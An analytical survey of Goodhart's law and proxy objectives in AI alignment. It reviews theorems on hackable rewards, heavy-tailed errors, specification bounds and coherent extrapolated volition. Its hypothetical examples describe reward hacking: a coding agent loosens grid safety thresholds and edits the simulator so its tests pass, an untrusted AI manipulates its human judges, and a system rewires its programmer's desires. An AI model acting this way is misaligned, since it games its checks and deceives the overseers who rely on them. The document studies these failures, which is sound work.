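Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can still fail when its designers have listed everything that matters. They consider tradeoff proxies, which rise with every feature people care about but may trade one feature for another at different rates from V.

Their theorem concerns the frontier, the states where raising any feature would mean lowering another. If the features are bounded, a tradeoff proxy that drives V down to a given level exists exactly when V is at or below that level in at least one frontier state. This is because, for any frontier state, they can construct a proxy that rises with every feature and is highest only at that state. Fully optimising that proxy leads to that state, even if people dislike it.

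In Neth's example, the frontier runs from all happiness to all beauty, and each end is worth 4.25. So even a proxy that counts both features can do as much damage as one that ignores beauty, but only if its error is large. Suppose the proxy is U = wx + y, where w is the factor by which it overweights happiness.

| Weight on happiness, w | Happiness, x | Beauty, y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
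| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness causes a loss of less than 0.2, even with unlimited optimisation. For people who start at (3, 3), any proxy that overweights happiness by less than a factor of four improves on the status quo. These imperfect proxies never become harmful, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees only that some bad tradeoff proxy exists.

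Cross and colleagues illustrate the bad kind with an AI system that runs a restaurant. Its objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on each. But the objective may weight them so that the highest-scoring plan is to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, leaving no customer satisfied.

Counting every feature does provide some protection. The system will always move towards the frontier, so it will not destroy one good thing without gaining another. It could reach the worst state of all only if the frontier included a state that did not beat any other state in every respect, and people liked that state least. Cross and colleagues concede that feasible regions with such a state are "not terribly natural". In Neth's example, the worst state has neither happiness nor beauty, so no proxy that counts both would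 choose it.

### Getting every comparison right

An unhackable proxy never ranks two policies in the wrong order, so it would be safe however training proceeded. Skalse and colleagues prove that hardly any such proxies exist when a system has a rich choice of policies.

The cleaning robot's proxy of one point per room was hackable because the owner valued the kitchen at 3 and the other two rooms at only 1 and 1.5. Cleaning those two rooms therefore scored higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, but was worth less to the owner. If the kitchen were worth only 2, there would be no such reversal among the eight possible choices of rooms, and the proxy would be unhackable.

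Now suppose the robot acts at random, cleaning the whole house with a probability of 40% and otherwise doing nothing. On average, it earns a proxy reward U of 1.2, and the value to the owner, V, is 1.8. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a U of 1 and a V of 2. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to acting at random therefore raises U but lowers V, so the proxy is hackable after all.

The same trick works in general. If U and V never disagree about a ranking, and each prefers some policies to others, then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. A gamble can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. For any other policy, one value of λ makes the gamble match it on V, and one makes the gamble match it on U. In the robot's case, the gamble matches cleaning only the kitchen at λ = 0.44 on V and λ = 0.33 on U. Whenever the two values differ,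 a gamble with λ between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other. So U and V never disagree only if the two values are equal for every policy, and then U and V rank all policies identically.

This argument applies only to a robot that can stick to one side of a gamble. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that apply the same rule at every step. Their proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If U and V assign different weights, and the policy can vary in every direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other. The theorem still applies if training restricts the robot to policies within some small margin of the best, or to those with almost no randomness.

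The theorem counts a proxy as hackable however small the reversal is, so it doesn't distinguish a nearly exact proxy from one that would lead to disaster. Suppose the owner values the kitchen at 2, and the proxy values it at 2.01 and gets the other two rooms exactly right. This proxy is hackable, but it is never off by more than 0.01, so the owner can lose at most 0.02 in value when the robot maximises it. In fact the owner loses nothing, because the robot cleans every room.

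The definition of hackability also counts reversals that no training process would find. Skalse and colleagues mention a policy that earns little from the proxy but is enormously valuable, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. That policy makes the proxy hackable, but nobody would worry if the robot never found it. They suggest future work should ignore small reversals and weight the others by how likely training is to encounter them.

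They conclude that if V includes everything people value, a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes is hackable with respect to V, because it differs from V. They infer that designers should either restrict the policies a system can adopt or control how hard it optimises, and should test a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. That is good advice, but for the reasons above, their conclusion does not imply that every narrow reward is dangerous.

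### Restricting the choice of policies

When the number of policies is finite, however, the original theorem by Skalse and colleagues states that every V has an unhackable proxy that is neither indifferent between all the policies nor a mere copy of V's ranking. One can construct such a proxy by gradually changing a copy of V towards the reverse ranking and stopping when it first rates two policies as equal that V ranks differently. No pair has been reversed at that point, so the proxy differs from V but is still unhackable.

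*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, corrects the theorem by adding a condition. The points that record how often each policy takes each action in each situation must not all lie on a single line. Suppose a robot has one room and three policies, which are to clean it never, half the time or always. Any reward either favours cleaning more often, favours cleaning less often or treats all three policies as equal. A reward that ties any two of the policies therefore ties all three, so there is no intermediate proxy. The condition excludes only cases as simple as this one, and the main lesson of the theorem still holds.

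Still, the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists. Designers have to find it, and whether a candidate qualifies can depend on small details. If the owner values the three rooms equally, rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom gives an unhackable proxy, because the ignored kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. Rewarding it for the attic alone gives a hackable proxy, because the two ignored rooms together are worth more than the attic. Checking this requires knowing how much the omitted rooms matter, and designers use a proxy to avoid needing that kind of knowledge.

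*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory from mistaken rewards to mistaken predictions. It calls a model of the world exploitable if it leads a planner to prefer the worse of two policies. On any policy set rich enough for Skalse and colleagues' theorem, a flawed model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly or rates them all the same. The earlier proof does not carry over, because a policy's value is not a simple weighted sum of the probabilities in the model. The new proof compares how the true and predicted values change as the policy varies, and shows that the two rankings must be identical unless some small change in policy raises one value while lowering the other, which makes the model exploitable.

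The reassuring theorem does not carry over to finite sets of policies. The paper gives a counterexample with two situations and three policies. Whatever the model predicts, one policy always collects the full reward, another never collects any, and the third falls in between. Every model therefore ranks the three correctly, so none can differ from the true ranking while avoiding a reversal. The counterexample does not show that finite choices are dangerous, since a planner choosing among these three policies could not go wrong.

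The paper's most useful result for a proposer comes from ignoring small reversals. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and a reversal counts only if both the true and the predicted gap between the two policies exceed ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured as the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. Then no reversal of that size can occur if the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps it looks ahead, is at most

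H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and predictions off by at most one percentage point, H is 11 steps. Planning about 100 steps ahead with the same assurance would require predictions a hundred times more accurate. The paper proves that this bound cannot be improved in general. Unlike the impossibility theorems, the bound lets a designer calculate how much accuracy is enough, but the designer has to know δ for every action in every situation, including those nobody has tried.

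### Being right almost everywhere

Many practical tests measure how often a system's judgments agree with people's. Cross and colleagues study an idealised version, in which researchers can guarantee that U and V disagree on at most some chosen share of all possible states. They ask whether a catastrophic proxy, one whose unlimited optimisation drives V to its lowest possible value, could still pass this test.

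Values run from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. The railway junction has four states. The table gives the original example and a variation in which people regard the best state as perfect.

| Outcome | V | Catastrophic U | V with a perfect state | Catastrophic U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
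| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In the original example, one wrong value is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove that the same holds in any finite world where people value some states more than others but regard none as perfect. A test that permits even one wrong value therefore lets a catastrophic proxy through, so the only stricter test is one that requires every value to be correct.

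Perfect states make it harder for a proxy to be catastrophic. If people value going straight at 1.0, a proxy that overrates only the crash produces a tie between the two. To be catastrophic, the proxy must also underrate going straight, which makes it wrong about two of the four states. In general, if V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If people regarded a tenth of all states as perfect, such a proxy would have to be wrong about more than a tenth of all states.

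A proxy that is not catastrophic may still be unsafe, because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if V collapses under every kind of optimiser. In the tie, a Boltzmann optimiser divides its choices between the two top-scoring outcomes in proportion to their initial probabilities. If the crash had an initial probability of one in a thousand and the other three outcomes were equally likely, the optimiser would end up choosing the crash about 0.3% of the time. Another optimiser might break the tie by always choosing the crash.

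Cross and colleagues find that in a continuous world, no level of accuracy short of perfection guarantees that a proxy is safe. They represent a state as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. V varies smoothly with these numbers and reaches both 0 and 1. A proxy passes their test if the probability that it differs from V by more than a tolerance α, at a randomly sampled state, is below a rate β. They prove that for every such V and all positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

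The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to V at its worst state. Suppose that a state is a single number x, that V = x, and that the researchers sample x evenly between 0 and 1. They demand that U be within 0.02 of V at more than 99.9% of states. The construction has three steps:

1. Cap V at 0.99 and raise its lowest values to 0.01. This moves no value by more than 0.01, which is within the tolerance, and leaves room above for a spike.
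2. Near x = 0, the worst state, make U climb steeply to 1 over a distance of 0.0003.
3. Add an equally steep dip to 0 around x = 0.5, so that U still covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

The spike and the dip together cover 0.09% of the states, so the proxy passes, but the state with the highest proxy score is now the worst of all.

A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from an even spread over all states shows the problem only under high optimisation pressure. The average V starts at 0.5. At a pressure of k = 500, nearly all the probability lies close to the best state, and the average V is about 0.99. By k = 1,000, the spike holds more than a third of the probability and the average has fallen to about 0.62. By k = 2,000, it is below 0.001.

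This is consistent with the guarantee that optimising a proxy within ε of V at every state loses at most 2ε, because the researchers' test allows larger errors at fewer than one state in a thousand, and the whole loss occurs there. If U had to be within 0.02 of V at every state, the spike could not exist, and the loss could never exceed 0.04. A proposer therefore gains far more from ruling out large errors than from making them rarer. However, no finite number of sampled states can rule them out without some further assumption about how quickly U and V can change.

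Deliberately testing the worst state helps only a little. If there is only one worst state and the researchers always test it, no proxy can have its spike there, but a proxy can still have its spike close enough to that state to bring V as near to zero as one likes.

Cross and colleagues say the spike is "not particularly natural", but a spike like this is less contrived when states have many dimensions. A region that covers half the range in each of ten dimensions fills only about 0.1% of the space, so an error can be broad in every dimension and still be rare in a random sample. A system might make such an error simply because its training data covered few unusual combinations of circumstances.

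### From existence to likelihood

Most of these theorems show that, for a given standard, at least one bad proxy meets it. They don't establish how many of the proxies that meet it are bad, or how often training would produce a bad one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. The theorem on omitted features, by contrast, applies to every proxy that leaves something out. But it doesn't establish whether a trained system's objective would leave anything out, or whether the result would be worse than the status quo, both of which depend on the case.

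In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the stronger claim that severe failure is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, but they base this on assumptions about how errors are distributed. The existence of a bad proxy would not be enough to support their claim. In Neth's example, proxies that overweight happiness do little harm if the error is small and a lot if it is large, and a designer cannot learn which kind to expect from a theorem that only proves bad proxies exist.

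The existence of catastrophic proxies matters more when somebody is choosing among the proxies that pass. An attacker who could tamper with training and wanted the trains to crash would need only one wrong value, so a test that allowed one would not stop them. Developers who keep submitting systems until one passes can select for such faults without meaning to. In either case, a high rate of agreement between U and V is weak evidence of safety, even if catastrophic proxies are very rare among those that ordinary training would produce.

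## How likely is it that a proxy fails badly?

We can prove that a bad proxy exists by adding a thin spike to V at its worst state, but this doesn't show how often an ordinary proxy would be bad. Estimating that requires an assumption about the errors proxies usually contain. The simplest assumption is that the error is random noise, unrelated to how good an option is. Even then, the result depends heavily on how often the noise takes extreme values.

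### The shape of the errors

If the goal and the error are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, as in Garrabrant's example, an option that scores t is worth t/2 on average, so options with higher scores are still better on average. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, shows that this can fail under slightly different assumptions. He imagines a government programme that runs trials of two thousand health interventions, whose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An intervention's expected quality is half its score if the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1, but only a tenth of its score if that standard deviation is 3.

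If half the trials are precise and half are noisy, and nobody knows which are which, a high score is evidence that the trial was noisy.

| Score | Chance that the trial was precise | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 10 | almost zero | 1.00 |

An intervention that scores 4.5 is probably worse than one that scores 2.5. Expected quality eventually rises again at higher scores, but only because the noise in this example is never worse than 3. When Neyman lets the noise level vary without a fixed limit, expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a score of about 2.8, and is lower at any higher score. In Arbital's ten-action example the unreliable estimates belonged to the bad actions, but here the interventions in noisy trials are just as good as the others.

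Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, find that what happens under arbitrarily strong selection depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Normal errors are light-tailed. If V and the error are independent standard normal variables that add up to 8, an even split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as an error of 8 and a V of 0, so a very high score usually comes with a high V. With a heavy-tailed error, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error and carries almost no information about V.

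Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the exact statement. Let X be the error, U − V, and suppose that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When two such errors have a huge sum, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
- V has a much thinner tail than X, so that for some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

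Then the average V of the options that score at least t approaches the average V of all options as t grows, so the benefit of selection disappears. They also prove a converse for errors with very thin tails, such as normal errors. If V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected options then grows without limit as t grows.

A small example shows both results. Suppose every option is worth either 0 or 10 with equal probability, so a random option is worth 5 on average. The table gives the average value of the options that score above a threshold for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 5, exponential with a mean of 5, and a power law where the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x².

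| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.68 | 8.81 | 9.92 |
| 20 | 9.99 | 8.81 | 8.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 8.81 | 5.52 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 8.81 | 5.05 |

At the lowest threshold the power-law proxy is the best of the three, so its results under mild selection don't predict its later decline. The exponential error is the borderline case, where extra selection neither helps nor hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak form of Goodhart's law and the decline in the last column a strong form.

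They also estimate how selective it is safe to be when errors may follow a power law. If the correlation between goal and proxy is ρ, they suggest keeping at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. That is roughly half of them at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, picking the best of a million options would require a correlation within about a trillionth of 1, which no real proxy is likely to have.

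"Catastrophic" here means only that strong selection does no better than picking at random. In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to their post, Thomas and Kwa prove that selection can't do worse than random if the error is independent of V, because a better option is then always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold. How bad a random pick is depends on the options. If a company's choice of supplier is no better than random, the company has only wasted its research, but a random arrangement of the world's matter would almost certainly contain no people.

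### When the errors depend on the value

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Thomas and Kwa apply their result to a plan for getting alignment research from an untrusted AI system by generating many documents and keeping those that human judges rate most highly. They conclude that the judges' errors need to be light-tailed. But a reader objects in a comment on the post that some of the documents might contain superhumanly clever manipulation, and that the resulting errors would not behave like independent noise. A high rating from a capable judge is ordinarily a sign of a good proposal, but not when the proposal was written to manipulate the judge.

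Without independence, light tails guarantee very little. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the error is an independent normal variable with a standard deviation of 2, the expected V is a fifth of the score and grows without limit. Now remove the error entirely from every option whose V is above 1 or below −1, and leave the rest alone. The proxy is more accurate than before, and it is still unbiased at every value of V. But the very best options no longer get lucky, so mediocre options with large errors crowd them out, and no amount of selection raises the average V above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because among the options that still have errors, those with higher V need less luck. The point stands either way.)

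Selection can also do far worse than chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of V, and only the thickness of its tail varies. If the tail is thickest for the worst options, selecting harder lowers the average V of the selected options without limit. A designer could not detect this by measuring the error's mean and variance, even for good and bad options separately.

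Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of which case applies to language models by scoring tens of thousands of pieces of text with two reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests and ambiguous in one, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. If the errors were also independent of V, optimising such a model would do no harm. But other researchers had already found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers the true quality of the output. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V, which would mean that the shape of the tails is not the main problem with these models.

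### How much would a designer have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* instead calculates how much information about V an objective must contain to be safe. The objective is a fixed proxy that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. The designer writes it without knowing exactly what the environment will allow. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy that scores best.

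The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards it for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes, and the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could easily have forbidden either trick after thinking of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

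The theorem turns this difficulty into a number. Values run from −1 to 1. Let q be the safety threshold, below which average performance counts as catastrophic. Let b be the average result of optimising an arbitrary goal unrelated to what people want, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about that exact outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Then an objective that keeps average performance at or above q must contain at least

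(1/p) × [q log₂(q/b) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about V. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence. It measures roughly how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is roughly how many times the designer has to do so.

To see why the two multiply, suppose that outcomes fall into a billion equally likely groups, and that only one group will be possible. The designer doesn't know which, so the objective has to rank outcomes sensibly within every group. Suppose also that one outcome in a thousand is safe, so identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. With a threshold of 0.5, only half the groups need a safe outcome at the top, which lowers the average to 5 bits per group. Because any half will do, the designer needs about one bit fewer per group. The total for a billion groups is therefore about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

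Unlike most of the impossibility theorems, this one concerns the average result, so it would make failure the expected outcome for any objective that contained too little information. But how much is too little depends almost entirely on the numbers that go in. With the threshold still at 0.5:

| Result of an arbitrary goal, b | Attainability, p | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | one in a thousand | 500 bytes |
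| 0.001 | one in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| one in a trillion | one in a billion | 2.4 gigabytes |
| 0.001 | one in a billion billion | 500 million gigabytes |

The half gigabyte must all be information about what people want. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 4 billion of them. At ten seconds each, they would take one person about 5,500 years of full-time work, or 5,500 people one year. This would be expensive but not impossible, and ordinary human writing also contains a great deal of information about what people want.

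The paper suggests much larger figures, since specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But the bound depends only on the logarithm of b, as the third row of the table shows. For the expression in square brackets to reach even one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Since b includes half the standard deviation, the result of optimising an arbitrary goal would have to be almost perfectly constant as well as almost exactly zero. Unless b is that small, nearly all of the theorem's strength has to come from the attainability factor.

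### Does generalisation rescue the designer?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. In the coding example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, including every prompt and log entry. Under this assumption, if two records differ by one character in a log, knowing that people like the first doesn't help predict whether they like the second. Real preferences are not like this, and machine learning works only because similar cases usually call for similar answers.

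The paper acknowledges the problem and offers a second theorem. It assumes that outcomes form known clusters, that people value everything within a cluster equally, and that the values of different clusters are independent. The same bound then holds, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cluster. The paper argues that this may not help much. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are equally attainable, then either a whole cluster is possible or none of it is, so a cluster is no more attainable than a single outcome and p stays the same.

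This reply depends on how strongly the possibility of one outcome is correlated with the possibility of similar ones. Suppose instead that a cluster contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is then 63%, and the requirement drops from 4 billion bits to about six. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but with a range that wide, we can conclude little from the theorem about any particular system until somebody estimates attainability for it.

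Some clusters may also be highly attainable. An agent can stay switched off in almost any environment, and people would probably value most of the resulting futures about equally, since life would continue without the agent. If those futures form a cluster that the agent can recognise, p is close to 1 and a safe objective takes little information to specify. Such an objective would be useless, but the theorem's bound applies to every safe objective, including useless ones. A bound on the information needed for an objective that is both safe and valuable would be more informative, though it would raise the same questions about generalisation.

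The theorem does not apply to an agent whose objective keeps changing in response to people's feedback. The paper recommends designing agents this way so that the designer has to specify less in advance, but it does not establish when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Is failure built into control itself?

Some people argue that no such calculation is necessary because every control system fails. A controller can act only on a measurement of the thing it controls, and every measurement contains some error. They argue that if the controller pushes hard enough on the measurement, the error must dominate.

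Ordinary noise in a proxy need not cause larger errors as optimization gets stronger, even though Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of error unavoidable. Suppose a government wants to reduce the number of mosquitoes and has only rough counts for each county. It will spend too much in some counties and too little in others, but the mosquito population will still fall, and trying harder won't make it rise. Similarly, a thermostat whose sensor is never wrong by more than one degree can keep a room within about a degree of the right temperature for as long as it runs.

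The mosquito programme would fail if officials could bribe the people who do the counting, because reported numbers could then fall without any fall in the mosquito population. Defenders of the general claim reply, correctly, that bribery is also a measurement error, but it differs from noise. Better traps and larger samples reduce noise and the waste it causes, but they don't prevent bribery, because that error comes from the controller's own actions. The general claim therefore also depends on the premise that a strong enough optimiser will always have some way to affect the measurement without affecting the thing measured. That is plausible for a very capable AI system in an open-ended environment, but it is a claim about what the system can do and doesn't follow from the presence of error alone.

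### A race between learning and capability

A second reply is that the things people value tend to rise together across the outcomes a system can bring about. It is hard to make a country much richer without also making its people healthier, so a system that aimed only at wealth would also do a lot of other good. Only a very capable system could separate the two completely. So at any given level of capability, a proxy can be somewhat wrong and still be safe, but the margin of error shrinks as capability grows.

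The errors may shrink as well. If a system learns its objective from people, a more capable one should learn it more accurately. The outcome then depends on which shrinks faster, the errors or the margin. A wider search is more likely to include a plan that some flaw affects, so a system that considers a thousand times as many plans needs flaws about a thousand times rarer to keep the risk the same. Halving the error rate with each generation of systems would not be enough if each generation also searched ten times as widely.

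Nobody has shown whether optimists or pessimists are right about how likely a proxy is to fail badly. Optimists can argue that a system must understand people accurately to do much in a world full of them, so it should know human values well early on. But a system can know what people want without pursuing it. Better learning brings U closer to T without bringing T closer to V. The optimistic case therefore requires the learning process to have the right target from the start, or at least to stay correctable while its target is wrong.

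### People who care about each other imperfectly

If every imperfect goal led to disaster under strong optimisation, people's care for each other should lead to disaster too. A woman who loves her brother doesn't have an exact copy of his values. If she gradually became far more intelligent than anyone alive, the argument implies that she would eventually create a future he would find worthless. Most people in her position would be confident that they wouldn't do this. Either her concern for him is perfect in some sense that matters, or the prediction is right, or the argument is wrong.

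If human concern for relatives survives a large increase in intelligence, then a mechanism that can survive such an increase exists, and an imperfect copy of somebody's values can be good enough. One objection is that evolution spent a very long time building this concern into human brains, and nothing similar has shaped an AI system. That history explains where the concern came from but not how it works.

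Another response is that people's imperfect concern for each other does little harm because they never search hard enough to find the cases where it fails. But the sister also has some control over how she searches. She knows that if she rated a trillion plans for her brother's life and carried out the one that scored highest, she would probably be choosing a plan she had rated too highly by mistake, so she wouldn't choose that way. In this she differs from a system that simply maximises U, though the difference supports limiting optimisation as much as it supports trusting imperfect goals. The evidence is also weak, because it consists of people predicting their own behaviour at a level of intelligence that nobody has reached.

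The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a similar problem through the argument that a slightly wrong goal matches the right one only within a limited range of cases, so extreme optimisation leads to cases where the two are unrelated and the result is no better than random. He calls the argument less than airtight because it doesn't explain when or why the two goals stop matching. He also observes that the argument isn't specific to AI. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty.

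Taken at face value, the argument implies that most people's values would be disastrous by most other people's standards. Some readers might accept that conclusion, but Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than random if they had this kind of power. He suggests that if small differences between humans turn out not to be disastrous, this would be a clue about how much differences between humans and AI systems matter. The clue would be limited, because two people have far more in common than a person and a trained network do.

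### Which errors does training produce?

Yudkowsky has argued that if someone wrote an exact definition of worthwhile happiness in a thousand bytes and then began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would drop rapidly. Other examples delete one component of human values, such as the dislike of boredom. Carlsmith notes a reply by Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. Random changes to a short piece of code usually break it, but a network that has learned from millions of examples will make different kinds of errors, and the result depends on which kind.

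Training is much more likely to produce some functions than others, so counting the functions that fit the training examples isn't enough to tell how likely a bad failure is. The vast majority of functions that agree with people's judgments on a given set of examples behave arbitrarily everywhere else, and one picked at random would almost certainly fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that today's networks are often large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Classical statistics would predict that such networks perform badly on new data, yet they often perform best. Training evidently tends strongly to produce functions that carry over to new cases, at least when the new cases resemble the old ones.

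Thomas and Kwa treat optimisation as picking high scorers from a fixed pool of options, but acknowledge that real training has too many biases for this model to be accurate. Those biases could make the outcome better or worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate one way they could make it worse, using a simple recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes. Optimising harder for the system's measure of success then becomes harmful. Testing the system on past data would not reveal the problem, because its recommendations cannot change preferences that are already recorded.

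## Is coherent extrapolated volition immune because it aims at everything people value?

Designers cannot list everything people value, but they might be able to build a system that works it out. The best-known proposal of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that a superintelligent AI system should pursue what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had reflected further (Yudkowsky, 2004). A supporter has argued that this goal is immune to Goodhart's law because it leaves out nothing that people care about. Yudkowsky later qualified the proposal, but the argument concerns the original version.

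### The 2004 proposal

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred has decided on box A, but his *volition* is to have box B, since he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means predicting what somebody would want in harder cases, where more than one fact is missing.

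The system would start from everybody now alive and extrapolate them in four directions:

- They know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster or better. Somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might see a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and believes he is protecting others, but really acts out of hatred, which he considers no reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
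- They have "grown up farther together", so the system predicts how people would influence one another and does not extrapolate each of them alone.

People's wishes also govern the procedure. If Fred would not want a particular desire to count, the system ignores it.

Coherence means strong agreement among many of these extrapolated people, without strong disagreement from others. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing something about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

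Where people's wishes diverge, the system leaves the options open and waits for them to decide. If its predictions become too chaotic, it leaves the problem pending and either calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. Humanity may turn out to have no coherent extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky presents coherent extrapolated volition as a starting procedure, not a permanent government. One of its tasks would be to work out what procedure people would want in its place, which might not involve extrapolating anyone's volition.

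### The argument for immunity

Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about AI alignment, and others argue that measurement error makes Goodhart's law inescapable for any control system. A commenter replied to Worley that CEV is an exception. The commenter argued that optimising one criterion very hard pushes other things people care about too high or too low, but that this cannot happen if the criterion is "everything we value", because it leaves out nothing people care about.

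The commenter also asked whether Goodhart's law would ruin a plan to build a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, or one that simply shuts itself off within three months. A similar comment asked where the error is in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Worley replied that AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win without harmful side effects, and might have forgotten to include the part about side effects. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a program's formal target can be exactly what its designers mean by winning, even if they also want other things. A perfect target is therefore possible for some goals, but the goals in these examples can all be written down.

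The argument for CEV has four steps:

1. Optimising a criterion harms only what the criterion leaves out.
2. CEV's criterion is everything people value, or would value after reflection.
3. So it leaves out nothing that people value.
4. So optimising it will not harm anything that people value.

The first step is false as it stands. The restaurant system described by Cross and colleagues counted both meals and customer satisfaction, but it weighted them so badly that it could leave every customer unhappy. A supporter can repair the step by requiring the criterion to match the true objective, V, in every respect, including how much weight it gives each thing. The step is then true by definition, since the option with the highest V is the best one.

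The argument therefore depends on its second step, which must now mean that the formal target T, the goal the system is actually given, is identical to V. But "everything people value" only describes V. A system also needs a rule for working out what that description refers to, and the argument includes no reason to think that any particular rule would identify V correctly.

Another reason the commenter suggested is that immunity was probably among the main criteria for CEV's design. This is partly true, since Yudkowsky wanted an alternative to giving an AI system a list of ten moral principles. If human psychology contains 245 drives and the principles capture ten of them, the system will disregard the other 235. But a designer's intentions are very weak evidence of success, as he acknowledges in the paper: "Intentions are not always realized."

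### Counting every desire is not enough

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky himself describes a goal that omits no desire and still leads to disaster. A programmer tells an AI system to do what he wants, and the system scores one point for each unit of something he weakly desires and two for each unit of something he strongly desires. At first he weakly desires something rare, and 20 units of it would score 20 points. The system instead alters him to strongly desire iron atoms, because iron is easy to produce in bulk and 30 units of it score 60.

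Obvious repairs don't work. If the designers make the strength of his desires irrelevant, the system still has a reason to make him want something it can supply with near certainty. If they forbid the system to change him, it cannot talk to him, because conversation changes people too. If they forbid particular kinds of influence, it has a reason to look for kinds they didn't forbid.

Yudkowsky compares this system to a calculator that, when somebody enters 2 + 3, works out what it will itself display. Whatever it displays is therefore correct, whereas an ordinary calculator works out the sum and can be wrong.

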